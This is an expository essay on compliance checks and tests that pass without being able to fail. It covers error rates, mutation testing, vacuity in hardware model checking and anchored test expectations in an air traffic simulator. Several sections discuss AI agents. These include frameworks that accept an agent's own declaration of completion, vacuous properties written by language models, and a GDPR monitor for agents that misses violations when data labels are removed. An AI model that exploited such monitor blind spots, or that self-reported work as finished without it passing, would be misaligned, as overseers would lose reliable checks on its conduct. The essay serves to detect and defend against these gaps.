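# Compliance checks that cannot fail: how they arise in organisations run by software, and how to detect them

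## What it means for a check to be able to fail

A compliance monitor is a procedure that runs repeatedly and reports whether an organisation's conduct meets stated rules. Suppose a program checks a company's payment records every night and lists each payment that lacks a second person's approval. For a year the list has been empty. The staff may have obtained a second approval every time, or the program might have produced an empty list whatever they did, for example because it reads a folder to which nobody has added a record since last autumn. The log would contain the same 365 lines of "no violations" in either case, so rereading it cannot show which explanation is correct. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes the same problem in tests of an air traffic simulator, where a pass gave no information about whether the test would ever fail. To find that out, someone has to check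 what the program does when there is a violation.

A *check* is any procedure that examines something and returns pass or fail, and its *subject* is the thing it examines. A *control* is a check, or a rule backed by a check, that an organisation relies on to prevent or detect violations. The rule about second approvals and the nightly program are both controls, and the program is also a *compliance monitor* because it runs repeatedly. A *computational organisation*, as the term is used here, is one in which software, including AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks), produces much of the work, the records of the work and the checks on it. Other writers use the term differently.

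The last definition matters because in such an organisation the same software can both do the work and check it. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in the frameworks that run AI agents. The agent reports that it has finished, the framework marks the step complete, and the next step begins. The paper cites an agent framework that DeepSeek published in August 2026, whose documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later. The obvious repair is to add a separate check, but this works only if the check is reliable, and a bad one is hard to spot. When it wrongly accepts something, the system reports success, the receipt looks correct and nobody complains.

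### Four outcomes and two error rates

A subject is either sound or defective, and a check either passes it or fails it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The check passes it | The check fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound subject** | correct pass | false reject |
| **Defective subject** | false accept | correct failure, provided the reason is right |

Two rates measure how often the check goes wrong. The *false-accept rate*, α, is the share of defective subjects that the check passes. The *false-reject rate*, β, is the share of sound subjects that it fails. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the letters this way and insist on publishing both numbers, since either one alone is easy to make perfect. A check that rejects everything has α = 0, and one that accepts everything has β = 0. Both are useless, but the second is worse because it also certifies every subject. In statistics, α usually stands for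 false alarms and β for misses, as in *The Certainty Bound* (2026), a paper on the reliability of scientific findings. If a fail counts as the alarm, that is the reverse of the usage here.

An organisation tends to find out about β without trying, because people object when a check refuses their good work. Nobody objects to a false accept, so α usually stays unknown until someone measures it.

What the rates do to the meaning of a pass is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose one record in ten is defective, and take 1,000 records: 100 defective, 900 sound. A monitor that passes everything passes all 1,000, of which 100 are defective. A record that has passed therefore has a 10% chance of being defective, exactly what it had before the monitor ran. Now take a monitor with α = 5% and β = 2%. It passes 5 of the 100 defective records and 882 of the 900 sound ones, 887 in all. Writing p for the share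 of defective records,

P(defective | pass) = αp / (αp + (1 − β)(1 − p)) = 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.882) ≈ 0.0056

or about 0.6%. A pass from this monitor cuts the chance of a defect to roughly an eighteenth of what it was.

How much evidence a pass provides depends on the ratio (1 − β)/α, here 0.98/0.05 = 19.6, which means that a sound record is nearly twenty times as likely to pass as a defective one. For a monitor that passes everything, the ratio is 1, so even a year of passes provides no evidence that the records are sound. The ratio is also 1 for a monitor that fails half of all records at random. Some failures in the log therefore don't prove that a monitor works, because a working monitor must fail records more often when the violation is present than when it is absent.

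β also offers a rough way to read an empty log. A monitor with β = 2% that has gone through 1,000 perfectly sound records should have rejected about 20 of them by mistake, and if its mistakes are independent, the chance of no rejection at all is 0.98 to the power 1,000, less than two in a billion. A year of complete silence therefore fits an honest organisation only if the monitor almost never raises a false alarm. Simple mechanical checks can be that reliable (a program that tests whether a field is blank will seldom get it wrong), but for anything that involves judgement the silence is itself a reason to go and look.

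Software retries, and Bhardwaj and colleagues note that the false-accept rate compounds when a worker may resubmit after each rejection. With a false-accept rate (α) of 5% and four defective attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, if the attempts are independent. Resubmissions of nearly the same work will not be independent, so the true figure could be well below that. Still, a rate measured on single submissions is the wrong one to quote for a process that resubmits until the work passes.

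### Fail at what?

A single value of α can obscure which kinds of fault a check misses. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, examined a program he had written to verify packages of evidence about software. Some of its checks compared an identifier in the evidence with a copy declared elsewhere in the package. When he put wrong identifiers in the evidence, the program rejected the package and reported the mismatch. When he deleted the same identifiers, the program accepted the package, because it made the comparison only if both copies existed. Testing the check with wrong identifiers alone would not have revealed this flaw.

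A claim that a check "cannot fail" must specify a class of violations. A check cannot fail relative to a class if it passes every member of that class, so that α within the class is 100%. The overall α is an average over classes, weighted by how common each one is. In the earlier example of a monitor with α = 5%, if 95 of the 100 defective records hold a wrong value and 5 are blank, a monitor that catches every wrong value and passes every blank has an α of exactly 5%. The 0.6% figure is correct for this monitor as long as that mixture lasts. If whoever produces the records learns that blanks get through, or an upstream software update starts leaving the field empty, the defective records move into the class that the monitor cannot catch, and α rises towards 100% even though the monitor has not changed. In Hill's case, the party under examination supplied one of the two identifiers, and so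 decided whether the comparison took place.

Every check misses some kinds of problem. A program that looks for second approvals will pass a properly approved payment to a fraudulent supplier, but that isn't a flaw in the program, because its purpose is to check approvals. The kinds that matter are those within the check's stated purpose, because people rely on the check to detect them.

### Failing for the right reason

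A *correct failure* is a fail that the check returns because the violation is present, and for the reason that the check states. The second condition is easy to neglect. Hill kept 16 deliberately falsified packages and a script that ran his program on each of them. The script counted any exit code other than zero, which means success, as a refusal. It once reported that all 16 packages had been refused when the program had never started and each run had ended with code 127, a start-up failure. Months later, a wrong path in the command again led the script to report 16 refusals. That time he caught the error because he had also run a sound package, which should have passed but did not.

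A trial of a check needs a known good case as well as a known bad one. If both fail, something other than the violation is causing the failures. A stricter test also compares the stated reason for the failure with the planted defect. A record with a wrong total might fail because its date format breaks an unrelated rule, and the check on totals could then be not working without anybody noticing.

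Bhardwaj and colleagues build the distinction into their checks, which can return PASS, REJECT or INCAPACITY. INCAPACITY means that the check could not evaluate the work, and they allow it only when someone has invoked the check wrongly or one of the check's own files is missing or unreadable. An empty or garbled file from the agent that did the work counts as a REJECT, because producing that file was the agent's job. They treat "there was nothing to check" as a finding about the work. If a system records it as a technical problem, that finding is lost, and if it records it as a PASS, the check cannot fail when work is missing.

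### Testing the tests

Software engineers have had a way to measure whether tests can fail since the 1970s. Richard Lipton proposed *mutation testing* in a student paper in 1971 and later developed it with Richard DeMillo and Frederick Sayward. Budd (1980), in *Mutation Analysis of Program Test Data*, a doctoral thesis that Lipton supervised, credits him with the idea. In the procedure described in *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021), an engineer starts with a program that passes all its tests, makes one small change to a copy (such as replacing "and" with "or") and runs the tests again. The altered copy is a *mutant*. If any test fails, the mutant has been killed; if they all pass, it has survived, and the tests would have missed that fault. The score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number that some test could in principle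 kill. The second number is hard to determine because some changes don't affect what the program does. In a loop that counts up from zero in ones, "stop at 10" and "stop at 10 or more" behave identically, so no test can tell them apart. No general procedure can identify all such *equivalent mutants*, which *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (2018) attributes to the halting problem, the proven impossibility of deciding for every program whether it ever stops. The score is still more informative than *coverage*, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute, because a test can execute a line without checking the result. Hill cites a parser, a program that turns text into structured data, whose tests executed 83% of its statements but checked none of the parsed results.

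The method applies to compliance checks with little change. A tester alters sound records so that they break the rule, then runs the check on them. The share that passes is an estimate of α. Its accuracy depends on the alterations, and Bhardwaj et al. and Canedo both warn against letting whoever wrote the check choose them, since that person will think of the faults that the check already covers.

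If every mutant that a check fails to detect is discarded as equivalent, and therefore harmless, only detected mutants remain and the measured α is zero for any check. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by labelling each mutant as defective according to the change they make, before running any check on it. A label can still be wrong, and they report one that was. The tests also need to pass before any mutants are introduced. Hill once unknowingly started with a set of tests that was already failing, so every mutant counted as killed and his tool reported a perfect score.

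### Severity

In *Severe Testing* (2025), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo sets two conditions that data must meet to warrant a claim, which she calls the *severity requirement*. The claim must agree with the data, and it must be highly probable that the claim would not have passed the test so well if it were false. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) restates the negative half, weak severity, which says that a claim has no warrant if the test would probably have passed it even if it were false. The year of empty lists meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on a fact about the program that does not appear in the log. Mayo denies that a sincere attempt to find flaws is enough.

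For the claim "this record is sound", the probability in the second condition is close to 1 − α, the chance that a defective record would have failed. *The Certainty Bound* expresses a test's power to discriminate as the same kind of ratio as the 19.6 above, but concedes that Mayo's concept of severity also includes the specific error the test probes, which one number cannot express. As in the blank field example, a monitor can catch 95% of defective records and still provide no evidence that the fields are filled in.

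Many Bayesian statisticians reject severity because they hold that, once the data are known, only their probabilities under the competing hypotheses matter. Most of Mayo's paper is about this dispute, but it makes little difference to a compliance check. The only datum is a pass, and its probabilities under "sound" and "defective" are 1 − β and α, which come from the check's error rates. The calculation with 1,000 records was Bayesian and already used those rates.

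A check can lose the ability to fail in at least three ways. It may examine nothing and so find nothing wrong. Hardware engineers call this vacuity, as when the rule "every request receives an answer" holds in a design that never receives a request. The check may be self-attested, meaning that the party being checked controls the value that decides the result. Or the code under test may also compute the value the test expects, so that a single error changes both values and they still match.

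## How IBM's hardware verifiers found properties that held trivially

Checks that examine nothing became a practical problem in chip design in the 1990s, through a technique called *model checking*. An engineer describes a circuit as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and writes in a formal language a property that the circuit should have. A program called a model checker then tests the property against every behaviour that the description allows, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody chose to run. If a behaviour breaks the property, the program prints it step by step as a *counterexample*, which the engineer can follow to the fault. If none does, the program usually reports only that the property holds. Hill cites a survey in which the computer scientist Orna Kupferman criticises most of the tools for this.

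The property "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement" holds even for a circuit that never sends a request because a wire is stuck. An if-then statement is false only when the "if" part (the *antecedent*) is true and the "then" part is false, so a property whose antecedent is never true cannot be false. Derek Beatty and Randal Bryant described this problem in 1994 as *antecedent failure*.

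The IBM researchers Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh extended the idea in a 1997 conference paper and a longer 2001 article, *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking*. They saw that other parts of a property can also make no difference to the result, and used *vacuous pass* for any pass in which at least one part makes no difference. Outside model checking, the term usually has the narrower meaning of a pass from a check that examined nothing relevant. Hill warns that his use of the word does not follow the IBM definition.

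### One formula in five

The IBM group wrote that typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* quotes the rest of the claim, that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, its specification or its environment. With the request property, a wire in the design might be stuck at zero, the specification might name the wrong signal, or the environment (the part of the model that provides outside inputs) might never supply the input that triggers a request.

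The 20% figure rests on the group's own experience. The sentence gives no range and no number of designs or formulas, so "typically 20%" could sum up five projects or fifty. It also describes first runs, when a design and its properties are at their worst. "Always" needs even more caution, because it refers to warnings from a method that handled only a restricted class of formulas. Later methods examine more parts of more formulas, and they produce warnings that users do dismiss. Even so, the claim is that specialists who had no reason to cheat got many uninformative passes, and found out only because they built a tool to look for them.

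### Replacing one part at a time

The tool changes the property and runs the model checker again. In symbols, the request property is

G(¬request ∨ F acknowledge)

where G means "at every moment", F "now or at some later moment", ¬ "not" and ∨ "or". ("If request, then acknowledge" means the same as "no request, or acknowledge".) A part of the property is idle if the property would hold in this system whatever an engineer wrote in that part's place. There are infinitely many things to write there, but a single trial settles the matter if it uses the most demanding replacement.

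The replacement that makes a property hardest to satisfy depends on the part's *polarity*. It is "false" for a part under an even number of negations (positive polarity) and "true" for a part under an odd number (negative polarity). If the property holds with that replacement, it holds with any other. Verifiers therefore pick a part, count the negations above it, substitute "false" or "true" accordingly, and run the checker on the result.

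| Part replaced | Polarity | Replacement | What remains | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acknowledge | positive | false | G ¬request | no request ever occurs |
| request | negative | true | G F acknowledge | acknowledgements never stop coming |

The engineer runs the checker once more, on "no request ever occurs". If this holds, the engineer gets a warning that the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, the checker prints a counterexample, which is an execution that contains a request. The original property holds in every execution, so this request is acknowledged. Such an execution is called an *interesting witness*. It shows the property holding for the reason the engineer had in mind, and the engineer can inspect it.

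Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method in 1999 to CTL*, a much larger logic for statements about time. According to *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025), if the checker needs time C for a formula of length n, the vacuity check needs at most time proportional to C × n, so a formula with ten parts takes about ten extra runs. The check can take much longer when the same part occurs several times in a formula. For CTL, a smaller logic than CTL*, the problem then becomes co-NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method.

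Replacing one occurrence at a time can also miss a vacuous property when part of it repeats. "Whenever the alarm sounds, the alarm sounds" is true of any system. Replacing the second "alarm sounds" with false gives "the alarm never sounds", and replacing the first with true gives "the alarm always sounds". If the alarm sounds only some of the time, both new properties fail, so the method does not flag the original as vacuous. Ball and Kupferman describe another definition that does, by replacing every occurrence at once with a value that may vary freely from moment to moment. Neither definition catches an expected value that comes from the code under test, as in Canedo's air traffic simulator, because both sides of that comparison affect the result.

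### Changing the system instead

Unlike mutation testing, vacuity detection changes the property instead of the program. In a survey passage that Hill quotes, Kupferman calls vacuity and coverage "essentially the same", because both repeat the verification on a mutated input. A model checker visits every reachable state, so a visit is not enough to make a state covered. Ball and Kupferman count a state as covered, roughly, if changing a variable's value there makes the specification false.

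Vacuity detection identifies parts of a property that have no effect on whether the property holds. Changing the circuit and rechecking the properties finds a different gap, circuit behaviour that no property checks. Suppose the circuit also drives an error light that no property mentions. Every part of every property may still affect whether that property holds, in which case vacuity detection gives no warning. But an engineer who inverts the light's logic will find that all the properties still hold.

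Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) took the second route in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, testing properties that a language model had written for seven circuit designs. In each round they put 20 faults into a design, one at a time, and checked whether the properties still held. If the properties caught fewer than 85% of the valid faults, the language model received the missed ones and strengthened the properties. For six designs, the final properties caught between 90% and 100% of the valid faults. For the seventh, a memory controller, the score peaked at 36.8% in the fourth round, and further rounds caught nothing new. The researchers attribute this to timing faults that produced no visible failure within the number of clock cycles that the proof explored. As with equivalent mutants, a low score can come from the limits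 of the proof as well as from weak properties.

### Warnings that users ignore

Users of vacuity detection have complained that many of its reports mean little to them. The second row of the table shows why. A circuit that sends an acknowledgement on every clock tick satisfies the request property whether or not there are any requests. The cause could be a stuck wire, but some designers do this on purpose, and an engineer who gets dozens of such warnings will stop reading them.

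Shoham Ben-David, one of the original IBM group, and Kupferman replied in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* (2013) that the warnings can be ranked by how likely the changed property would be to hold in a random run. In such a run, a coin toss sets each signal at each tick. The chance that no request occurs in n ticks is 1/2ⁿ, which is less than one in a million after 20 ticks and falls towards zero as the run gets longer. The chance that acknowledgements never stop coming is 1. The warning about a system without any requests therefore goes to the top of the list, because that would hardly ever happen by accident, whereas a random circuit would produce a steady supply of acknowledgements anyway. Since real circuits are not random, the ranking is only a guide to which warnings to check first, and an engineer still has to judge each one.

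A property can also fail vacuously. Arie Gurfinkel and Marsha Chechik extended the definition to cover such failures in *Extending Extended Vacuity* (2004). Their test reverses the one for properties that hold. It replaces part of the property with the value that makes the property easiest to satisfy, then checks whether the property still fails. For example, the property "the circuit starts in the ready state, and every request eventually gets an acknowledgement" fails if the circuit starts in some other state, and it still fails when "true" replaces "acknowledgement". An engineer who reads the failure as a missing acknowledgement will search the wrong part of the design.

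### From proofs to test runs

Most organisations can't examine every possible behaviour of their systems, so they rely on tests or records of what happened. Ball and Kupferman extended vacuity to this situation with two definitions. A specification is *strongly vacuous* if no input can make the system exercise some part of it, and *weakly vacuous* if the tests that somebody ran did not exercise some part of it. Suppose a rule requires a second approval only for payments above 10,000 euros. If the payment software caps every payment at 5,000 euros, the rule is strongly vacuous and someone should ask what it is for. If the software allows payments above 10,000 euros but the year's records contain none, the rule is weakly vacuous, and a test with a large payment will fix this.

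Their treatment of monitors is closest to compliance work. They describe a monitor as a machine that moves from state to state as events arrive and gets stuck at a violation. One can check for vacuity by deleting one of the monitor's moves and running the same tests again. If every test still passes, none of them depended on that move. Where each event allows only one move, it is enough to log which moves the tests used.

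The same reasoning applies when the specification is itself a small program, such as one that compares a list before and after sorting to decide whether the sorting was correct. Suppose the sorting program silently drops repeated entries, and no test list has any. The tests may execute every line of the sorting program and find no fault, while the branch of the specification that counts repeated entries never runs. A test that reaches that branch exposes the fault. Ball and Kupferman recommend using the analysis alongside ordinary coverage because different people often design the system and the specification, and the two have different structures.

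Vacuity detection has since become routine in commercial model checkers. Vacuous passes also occur in the commands and test suites that decide whether an AI agent has finished its work, but Bhardwaj and colleagues find no equivalent detection there. They call an automatic test of whether a check constrained anything the most promising idea to borrow from formal verification, but they do not build one.

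### Properties written by language models

Language models have made it easy to write properties, including vacuous ones. In *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, Mali and Karfa (2026) ran two tools that use language models to write properties, SANGAM and AssertionForge, on two circuit designs. Of the 905 properties, 244 (27%) held vacuously. The paper reports shares from 21.66% to 35.88% for the four combinations of tool and design, although the counts behind the highest figure, 75 of 224, give 33.5%. IBM's 20% came from different designs and from properties written by people, so the difference between 20% and 27% is not evidence of a trend.

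Mali and Karfa attribute the trivial passes to properties that name signals missing from the circuit. In a smaller trial, a language model wrote 20 properties for a circuit that adds two four-bit numbers. Four of the properties referred to a signal called "tmp", which appears in the written specification but not in the circuit. One amounts to "if tmp is on, the lowest bit of the sum is the opposite of the correct value". That claim about the sum is wrong, but the property holds as long as tmp never comes on.

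This case is worse than the circuit without requests. The request property could still fail on a later version of the circuit that sends requests and ignores them, so the check is sound but has had no requests to test. The tmp property will pass any adder that lacks the signal, so no fault in such an adder can make it fail.

The usual measure of quality did not reveal the vacuous properties. The four sets scored between 70% and 86% on *formal coverage*, a combined measure of how thoroughly the properties exercise and check a design. Mali and Karfa attribute the high scores mainly to the vacuous properties. They may be right, but they give no scores with those properties removed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

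Ankireddy and colleagues built a vacuity step into LASA, their tool for writing security properties. LASA generated 450 properties for eight designs. Of these, 377 were correct, and 357 of the correct ones also passed the vacuity step, a loss of 5%. The prompts in the paper's appendix tell a language model to memorise nine theorems and judge each property by them. Five of the theorems are about how much time or memory a computation needs, which no property can satisfy or violate. The only one that gives a direct test requires running a model checker on the changed property. Ankireddy and colleagues report no trial of the step on properties known to be vacuous, so we don't know how often it accepts them. The loss is much lower than 27%, but that may be largely because the language model missed vacuous properties. Some of LASA's properties can fail, since they exposed five bugs in a deliberately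 faulty chip design from a 2024 competition.

A property can pass a vacuity check and still be wrong. In another trial, Mali and Karfa gave a language model the code of an adder with a mistake in its carry logic. The model wrote 14 properties, only five of which held for the correct adder. A property that accurately describes the mistake has no part that is irrelevant to the result, and it will also catch most changes to the faulty circuit, so it would do well under both vacuity detection and mutation of the design. Mali and Karfa advise taking properties from the specification and using the code only to get the signal names right.

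### A violation rate of zero

The request property has the same form as many compliance rules. "If the agent uses personal data for marketing, the customer consented beforehand" holds for any agent that never does marketing. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), Kahani, Barati and Addae tested a monitor for four such rules from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The rules require consent, use of data only for declared purposes, collection of no more data than the purpose needs, and no mention of a person after a request for erasure. The monitor examines each step an agent takes and blocks those that break a rule.

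The researchers tested it on four agents, for a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank, with 400 hostile dialogues each. In one dialogue, a user claims to have agreed to marketing the day before and asks the agent to sign them up. The dialogues fall into 32 groups of 50, divided by agent, rule and source of the prompts. With the monitor on and exact labels for the data in every message, no attack succeeded in any group.

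On its own, that result could also mean that the attacks never worked. Kahani and colleagues ran the same dialogues without the monitor and counted how often the agent committed the violation, which they call the *realization rate*. It ranged from 32% to 100% across the 16 pairs of agent and rule. The counts add up to 1,033 violations in 1,600 dialogues, which leaves 567 where there was nothing to block. In three of the 32 groups the agent committed no violation even without the monitor, so a monitor that was switched off would also have scored 0% there.

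A low realization rate also weakens the evidence from a monitor that misses no violations. If a monitor catches all n violations, and the violations are independent, its miss rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. This limit is about 3% for the shop agent's consent attacks, which produced 100 violations, and about 9% for the airline agent's erasure attacks, which produced 32. If there are no violations, there is no limit. These limits are optimistic because the researchers made half of the dialogues by rewording a handful of requests and reused prompts in the other half.

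They also designed the test so that violations could happen. Their agents did not refuse requests, had tools that accepted sensitive data, and received actual values to misuse, such as a date of birth. Without these, they write, some rules would have passed only because nobody could express the attack, which is antecedent failure in a test of an AI agent. A less obedient agent would commit fewer violations, so the realization rates apply only to this set-up, which used one small language model (gpt-4o-mini).

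The zeros mainly confirm that the program applies its rules as written, because, as the researchers say, a monitor given exact labels catches every violation by construction. In use, other software has to assign these labels by recognising what counts as an address or a medical detail. When the researchers randomly removed 10% of the data labels, the monitor missed up to 12% of the agent's violations, and when they removed half, it missed up to 60%. These percentages cover only dialogues with a violation, so they estimate the false-accept rate α directly.

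Attacks on the rule about declared purposes had a 0% success rate throughout that experiment. The rule reads a label for the purpose of each step, and the researchers had removed only data labels, so the change didn't affect what the rule read. A different rule from the one being tested can also produce a 0% success rate. With the consent rule switched off for the clinic's agent, consent attacks still failed because another rule blocked the same steps. The unmonitored agent had committed the violation in half of those dialogues.

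An organisation that uses a monitor daily can count how many cases each rule applied to, even though it has no unmonitored copy of itself for comparison. The monitor of Kahani and colleagues records every step it examines, including those it blocks. An auditor could use this record to work out whether "no marketing without consent" held for 40,000 marketing emails or for none. The nightly payment program could similarly print the number of payments it examined next to the number without a second approval.

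## Expected values taken from the code under test in an air traffic simulator

A test can examine thousands of relevant cases and still be unable to fail. Canedo found tests like this in an air traffic control simulator already in use. Their *assertions*, the statements that must be true for a test to pass, ran every time and compared a measured value with an expected one. But the tests took the expected value from the code under test, so some faults changed both values in the same way and they still matched. An expected value taken from the code under test is an *anchored expectation*.

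The study began with two defects that appeared a week apart in live sessions. In the first, the signal that an aircraft could begin its approach flickered on and off, and the aircraft rejected instructions that it should have accepted. In the second, an aircraft flew its *holding pattern*, a racetrack-shaped loop that an aircraft repeats over a fixed point while it waits, 8.5 nautical miles from that point. The loop had the right shape, and a suite of holding-pattern tests passed throughout because it checked the order of the legs but not the aircraft's position.

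Canedo responded with *property-based testing*. The programmer writes a rule that should hold for every input, rather than the expected output for one input as in an ordinary test, and a program generates hundreds of inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. The simulator now has 12 suites of these tests. They put it through 9,870 simulated runs in about 1.4 seconds, and all passed.

### How the fault cancelled out

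One of the rules concerns the width of the holding pattern, which should be twice the radius of the aircraft's turn. At a fixed angle of bank φ, the radius r depends on the speed v:

r = v² / (g tan φ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a fault in the simulator's speed table makes an aircraft hold at 200 knots instead of 230. The radius shrinks to (200/230)² = 0.76 of its correct value, and so does the width of the pattern. The test allows an error of 6% either way, so it should reject a pattern that is 24% too narrow.

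The check passed the pattern because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turn-radius function and the speed the simulated aircraft was flying. The table shows the effect, with the correct width set at 100.

| Speed in the simulator | Speed used for the expected width | Measured width | Accepted range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 knots (correct) | either source | 100 | 94 to 106 | pass |
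| 200 knots (faulty) | published speed, 230 | 76 | 94 to 106 | fail |
| 200 knots (faulty) | the aircraft's own speed, 200 | 76 | 71 to 81 | pass |

If a fault multiplies the measurement m and the expected value e by the same factor k, their ratio stays the same, since km/ke = m/e. Generating more inputs doesn't help, because k cancels for every input. The suite passed on each of the 29 changes that went into the simulator's core in one month.

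### Four routes into the result

Canedo identifies four ways the code under test can influence its own test result. The code may supply the expected value, as the turn-radius function did. It may supply the tolerance, so that a fault widens the range of accepted results. The test may read a *conditioning variable* from the run, a value that decides which expectation applies, such as the aircraft's speed. Or the code may help set up the scenario, for example if the test uses the turn-radius function to place the aircraft.

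Catalogues of bad testing habits already listed the first route, under names such as "Self-Test" and "the ugly mirror", mainly because it makes tests harder to read and maintain. Canedo found no earlier measurement of how many faults it hides. The tolerance route is only a possibility so far, since none of the 12 suites contained an example.

### What the suites caught

To measure what the suites could detect, Canedo made 366 distinct mutants (copies with one deliberate change each) of four modules and ran the property-based tests and the older hand-written tests on them separately. Both suites caught 120 of the mutants. The hand-written tests caught another 64 that the property-based tests missed, and the property-based tests caught 3 that the hand-written tests missed. Neither suite caught the remaining 179.

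The figure of 3 is weaker evidence about property-based testing than it seems. In the module for angles, the hand-written tests had already caught every mutant that changed the program's behaviour, so the new suites had none left to catch. The simulator also had 3,819 hand-written tests and only 47 in the new suites, which caught between 6 and 33 times as many mutants per test. The result does show that the 12 new suites of passing tests gave the developers little information they could not have got from the old ones.

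Anchoring was one cause, which Canedo tested by removing it from the holding module's tests. As found, those tests caught 12 of 46 mutants. Computing the turn radius in the test from published constants raised this to 13. Then replacing the aircraft's own speed with the speed that the rules prescribe for its altitude raised it to 21. This last step added no assertions and did not change the simulator.

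The same three tests catch all eight mutants, and six of the mutants are on the one line that selects the holding speed, so Canedo describes the eight as a single symptom. Anchoring accounts for only 9 of the module's undetected mutants, while another 15 are in two functions that the property-based tests never call.

The opposite experiment started with a sound test suite. After the first defect, the developers had added a timer that keeps an aircraft eligible for approach through gaps of up to four seconds. The tests for this timer calculated the length of each gap independently and compared it with a fixed limit, and they caught 18 of 19 mutants. Canedo changed one test to read the gap from the simulator's own timer, which a reviewer might welcome because it removes a duplicate calculation. After this change, the suite caught 14 of 19.

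Canedo recorded predictions before each run, and they were only partly right. For the timer, they got the direction right but named just two of the four mutants that the altered suite missed. The record is still useful because an explanation written after seeing the result can be made to fit almost any mutant.

### When anchoring does no harm

A search of all 12 suites found six anchored values, in three suites. Repairing all six let the tests catch 12 mutants they had missed, and two of the repairs accounted for 11 of these. Anchoring hides a fault if the anchored value sets the size that the test compares against and the fault changes that size in proportion. In one of the harmless cases, the anchored value was used in a time limit with several minutes to spare, so small changes to it made no difference.

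Whether a value is anchored also depends on which code the test is supposed to check. One test compares a low-altitude warning with the aircraft's vertical speed, which another part of the program calculates. When Canedo made mutants only in the warning code, 21 of 57 were caught both before and after the test was repaired. With mutants in the vertical-speed code as well, the repair raised the number caught from 39 to 42 of 121, and all three extra mutants were in the vertical-speed code. Similarly, a check that reads the approval limit from the payment system can catch a payment above that limit but not an error in the limit itself.

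This experiment is also evidence against a rival explanation, that the test misses faults because they occur too far from the point it checks. That distance was the same in both runs, which differed only in which code was mutated.

Following a published rule for writing good tests would undo the main repair. Under the rule, an expected value should be a constant, not something the test computes. The repaired holding test computes its expected width from constants that the tested module cannot change. The rule does guard against a drawback of the repair, because anyone who changes the speed limits must now change them in two places. But detection depends on where the expected value comes from, and a test that breaks the rule can still take its value from a source independent of the code under test.

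### Why other measures approve the test

The holding test runs the turn-radius function, so the function counts as covered. A stricter measure, *checked coverage*, counts a line only if it influences a value that an assertion examines. The function passes this too, because it influences both values being compared. Vacuity detection also finds no fault, because the test fails if an engineer replaces either limit on the width with "false", so both limits count as relevant. These methods check only whether the code can affect the comparison, so they miss that it affects both sides equally.

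The simulator's developers had also tried each rule against a fault that the rule's author picked by hand. These faults did not reveal that expected values had been taken from the code under test, but mechanically generated mutants did.

### A log that always showed the right answer

The mutants also revealed a missing test. When two aircraft are about to collide, the simulator should tell one to climb and the other to descend, but no test checked this. Canedo wrote one, and it failed on the simulator that people were using. A later step in the program changed the instruction to "climb" for any aircraft on final approach, regardless of the other aircraft. If both were on final approach, both climbed and stayed as close as before.

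The simulator's log could not have shown this because it recorded the directions that the program first chose, before the later step changed them, and those were opposite by design. All 147 logged encounters appeared to comply with the rule, and an auditor relying on the log would have found the same compliance even if every pair of aircraft had climbed together.

These results come from one simulator and one author, who wrote the code and both sets of tests with help from a language model. The simulator isn't public, so others can recompute the figures from the published data but cannot repeat the runs. The mutation tool never changed numeric constants, so some of the repaired tests may look safe partly because the tool could not change the values they rely on. The cancellation is algebraic, so it would occur in any system with the same arrangement. It is unknown how common the arrangement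 is elsewhere or how many faults it hides.

### Assertions that never run and code that nobody checks

A *rotten green test* passes ("green") although it contains an assertion that never runs, whereas an anchored test runs its assertions but their results are useless. Delplanque and colleagues described rotten green tests in 2019, and *RTj* (2019), by Martinez, Etien and colleagues, presents a tool that looks for them in Java programs. The tool found 427. In 253 of them the assertion depended on a condition, as in a test from Apache Flink, a data-processing system, where the assertions sit inside an "if" that is always false. Another 48 returned before reaching the assertion. A further 110 were fully rotten, including one that checks each item in a list that is always empty.

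The last example is a vacuous pass, like that of the nightly payment program that reads an empty folder. It is easier to find than anchoring because a tool can list the assertions in a test, record which ones run and report the ones that don't. Two projects accounted for 158 of the 427 rotten tests, so a team's habits probably matter a good deal.

*Pseudo-tested methods* are the corresponding problem in the code under test. A method is a named block of code that other code can call, and it is pseudo-tested if all the tests still pass when its entire body is deleted. Vera-Pérez and colleagues published a large study of these methods in 2019. *Extreme mutation*, a form of mutation testing, finds them by deleting whole method bodies. It needs far fewer runs than ordinary mutation testing because each method needs only one or a few mutants.

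*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to smaller pieces of code. The researchers collected 14,320 tests that four language models had written for 895 Java functions. For the tests that ran successfully, they emptied individual parts of the functions. When they emptied the blocks that handle errors, the tests failed after only about 10% of the deletions. Some tests never triggered the error, and others triggered it without checking what happened next. An update could therefore remove an error handler from code that an organisation relies on, and tests like these would usually still pass.

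### What language models write down as correct

A test needs an *oracle*, the part that decides whether the output is right. A programmer can take the expected output from a specification, but a language model often has little besides the code. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) surveys approaches to writing oracles, and 60% of those approaches put the tested method's code into the model's prompt. If that code is wrong, the model may copy the mistake into the test.

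Canedo's holding test recomputes the expected value on every run, so a later fault changes the expected value too. A language model usually writes the expected value as a constant, so its test can catch later changes. However, the test cannot catch a fault that was present when the model wrote it, and it will fail when somebody corrects that fault.

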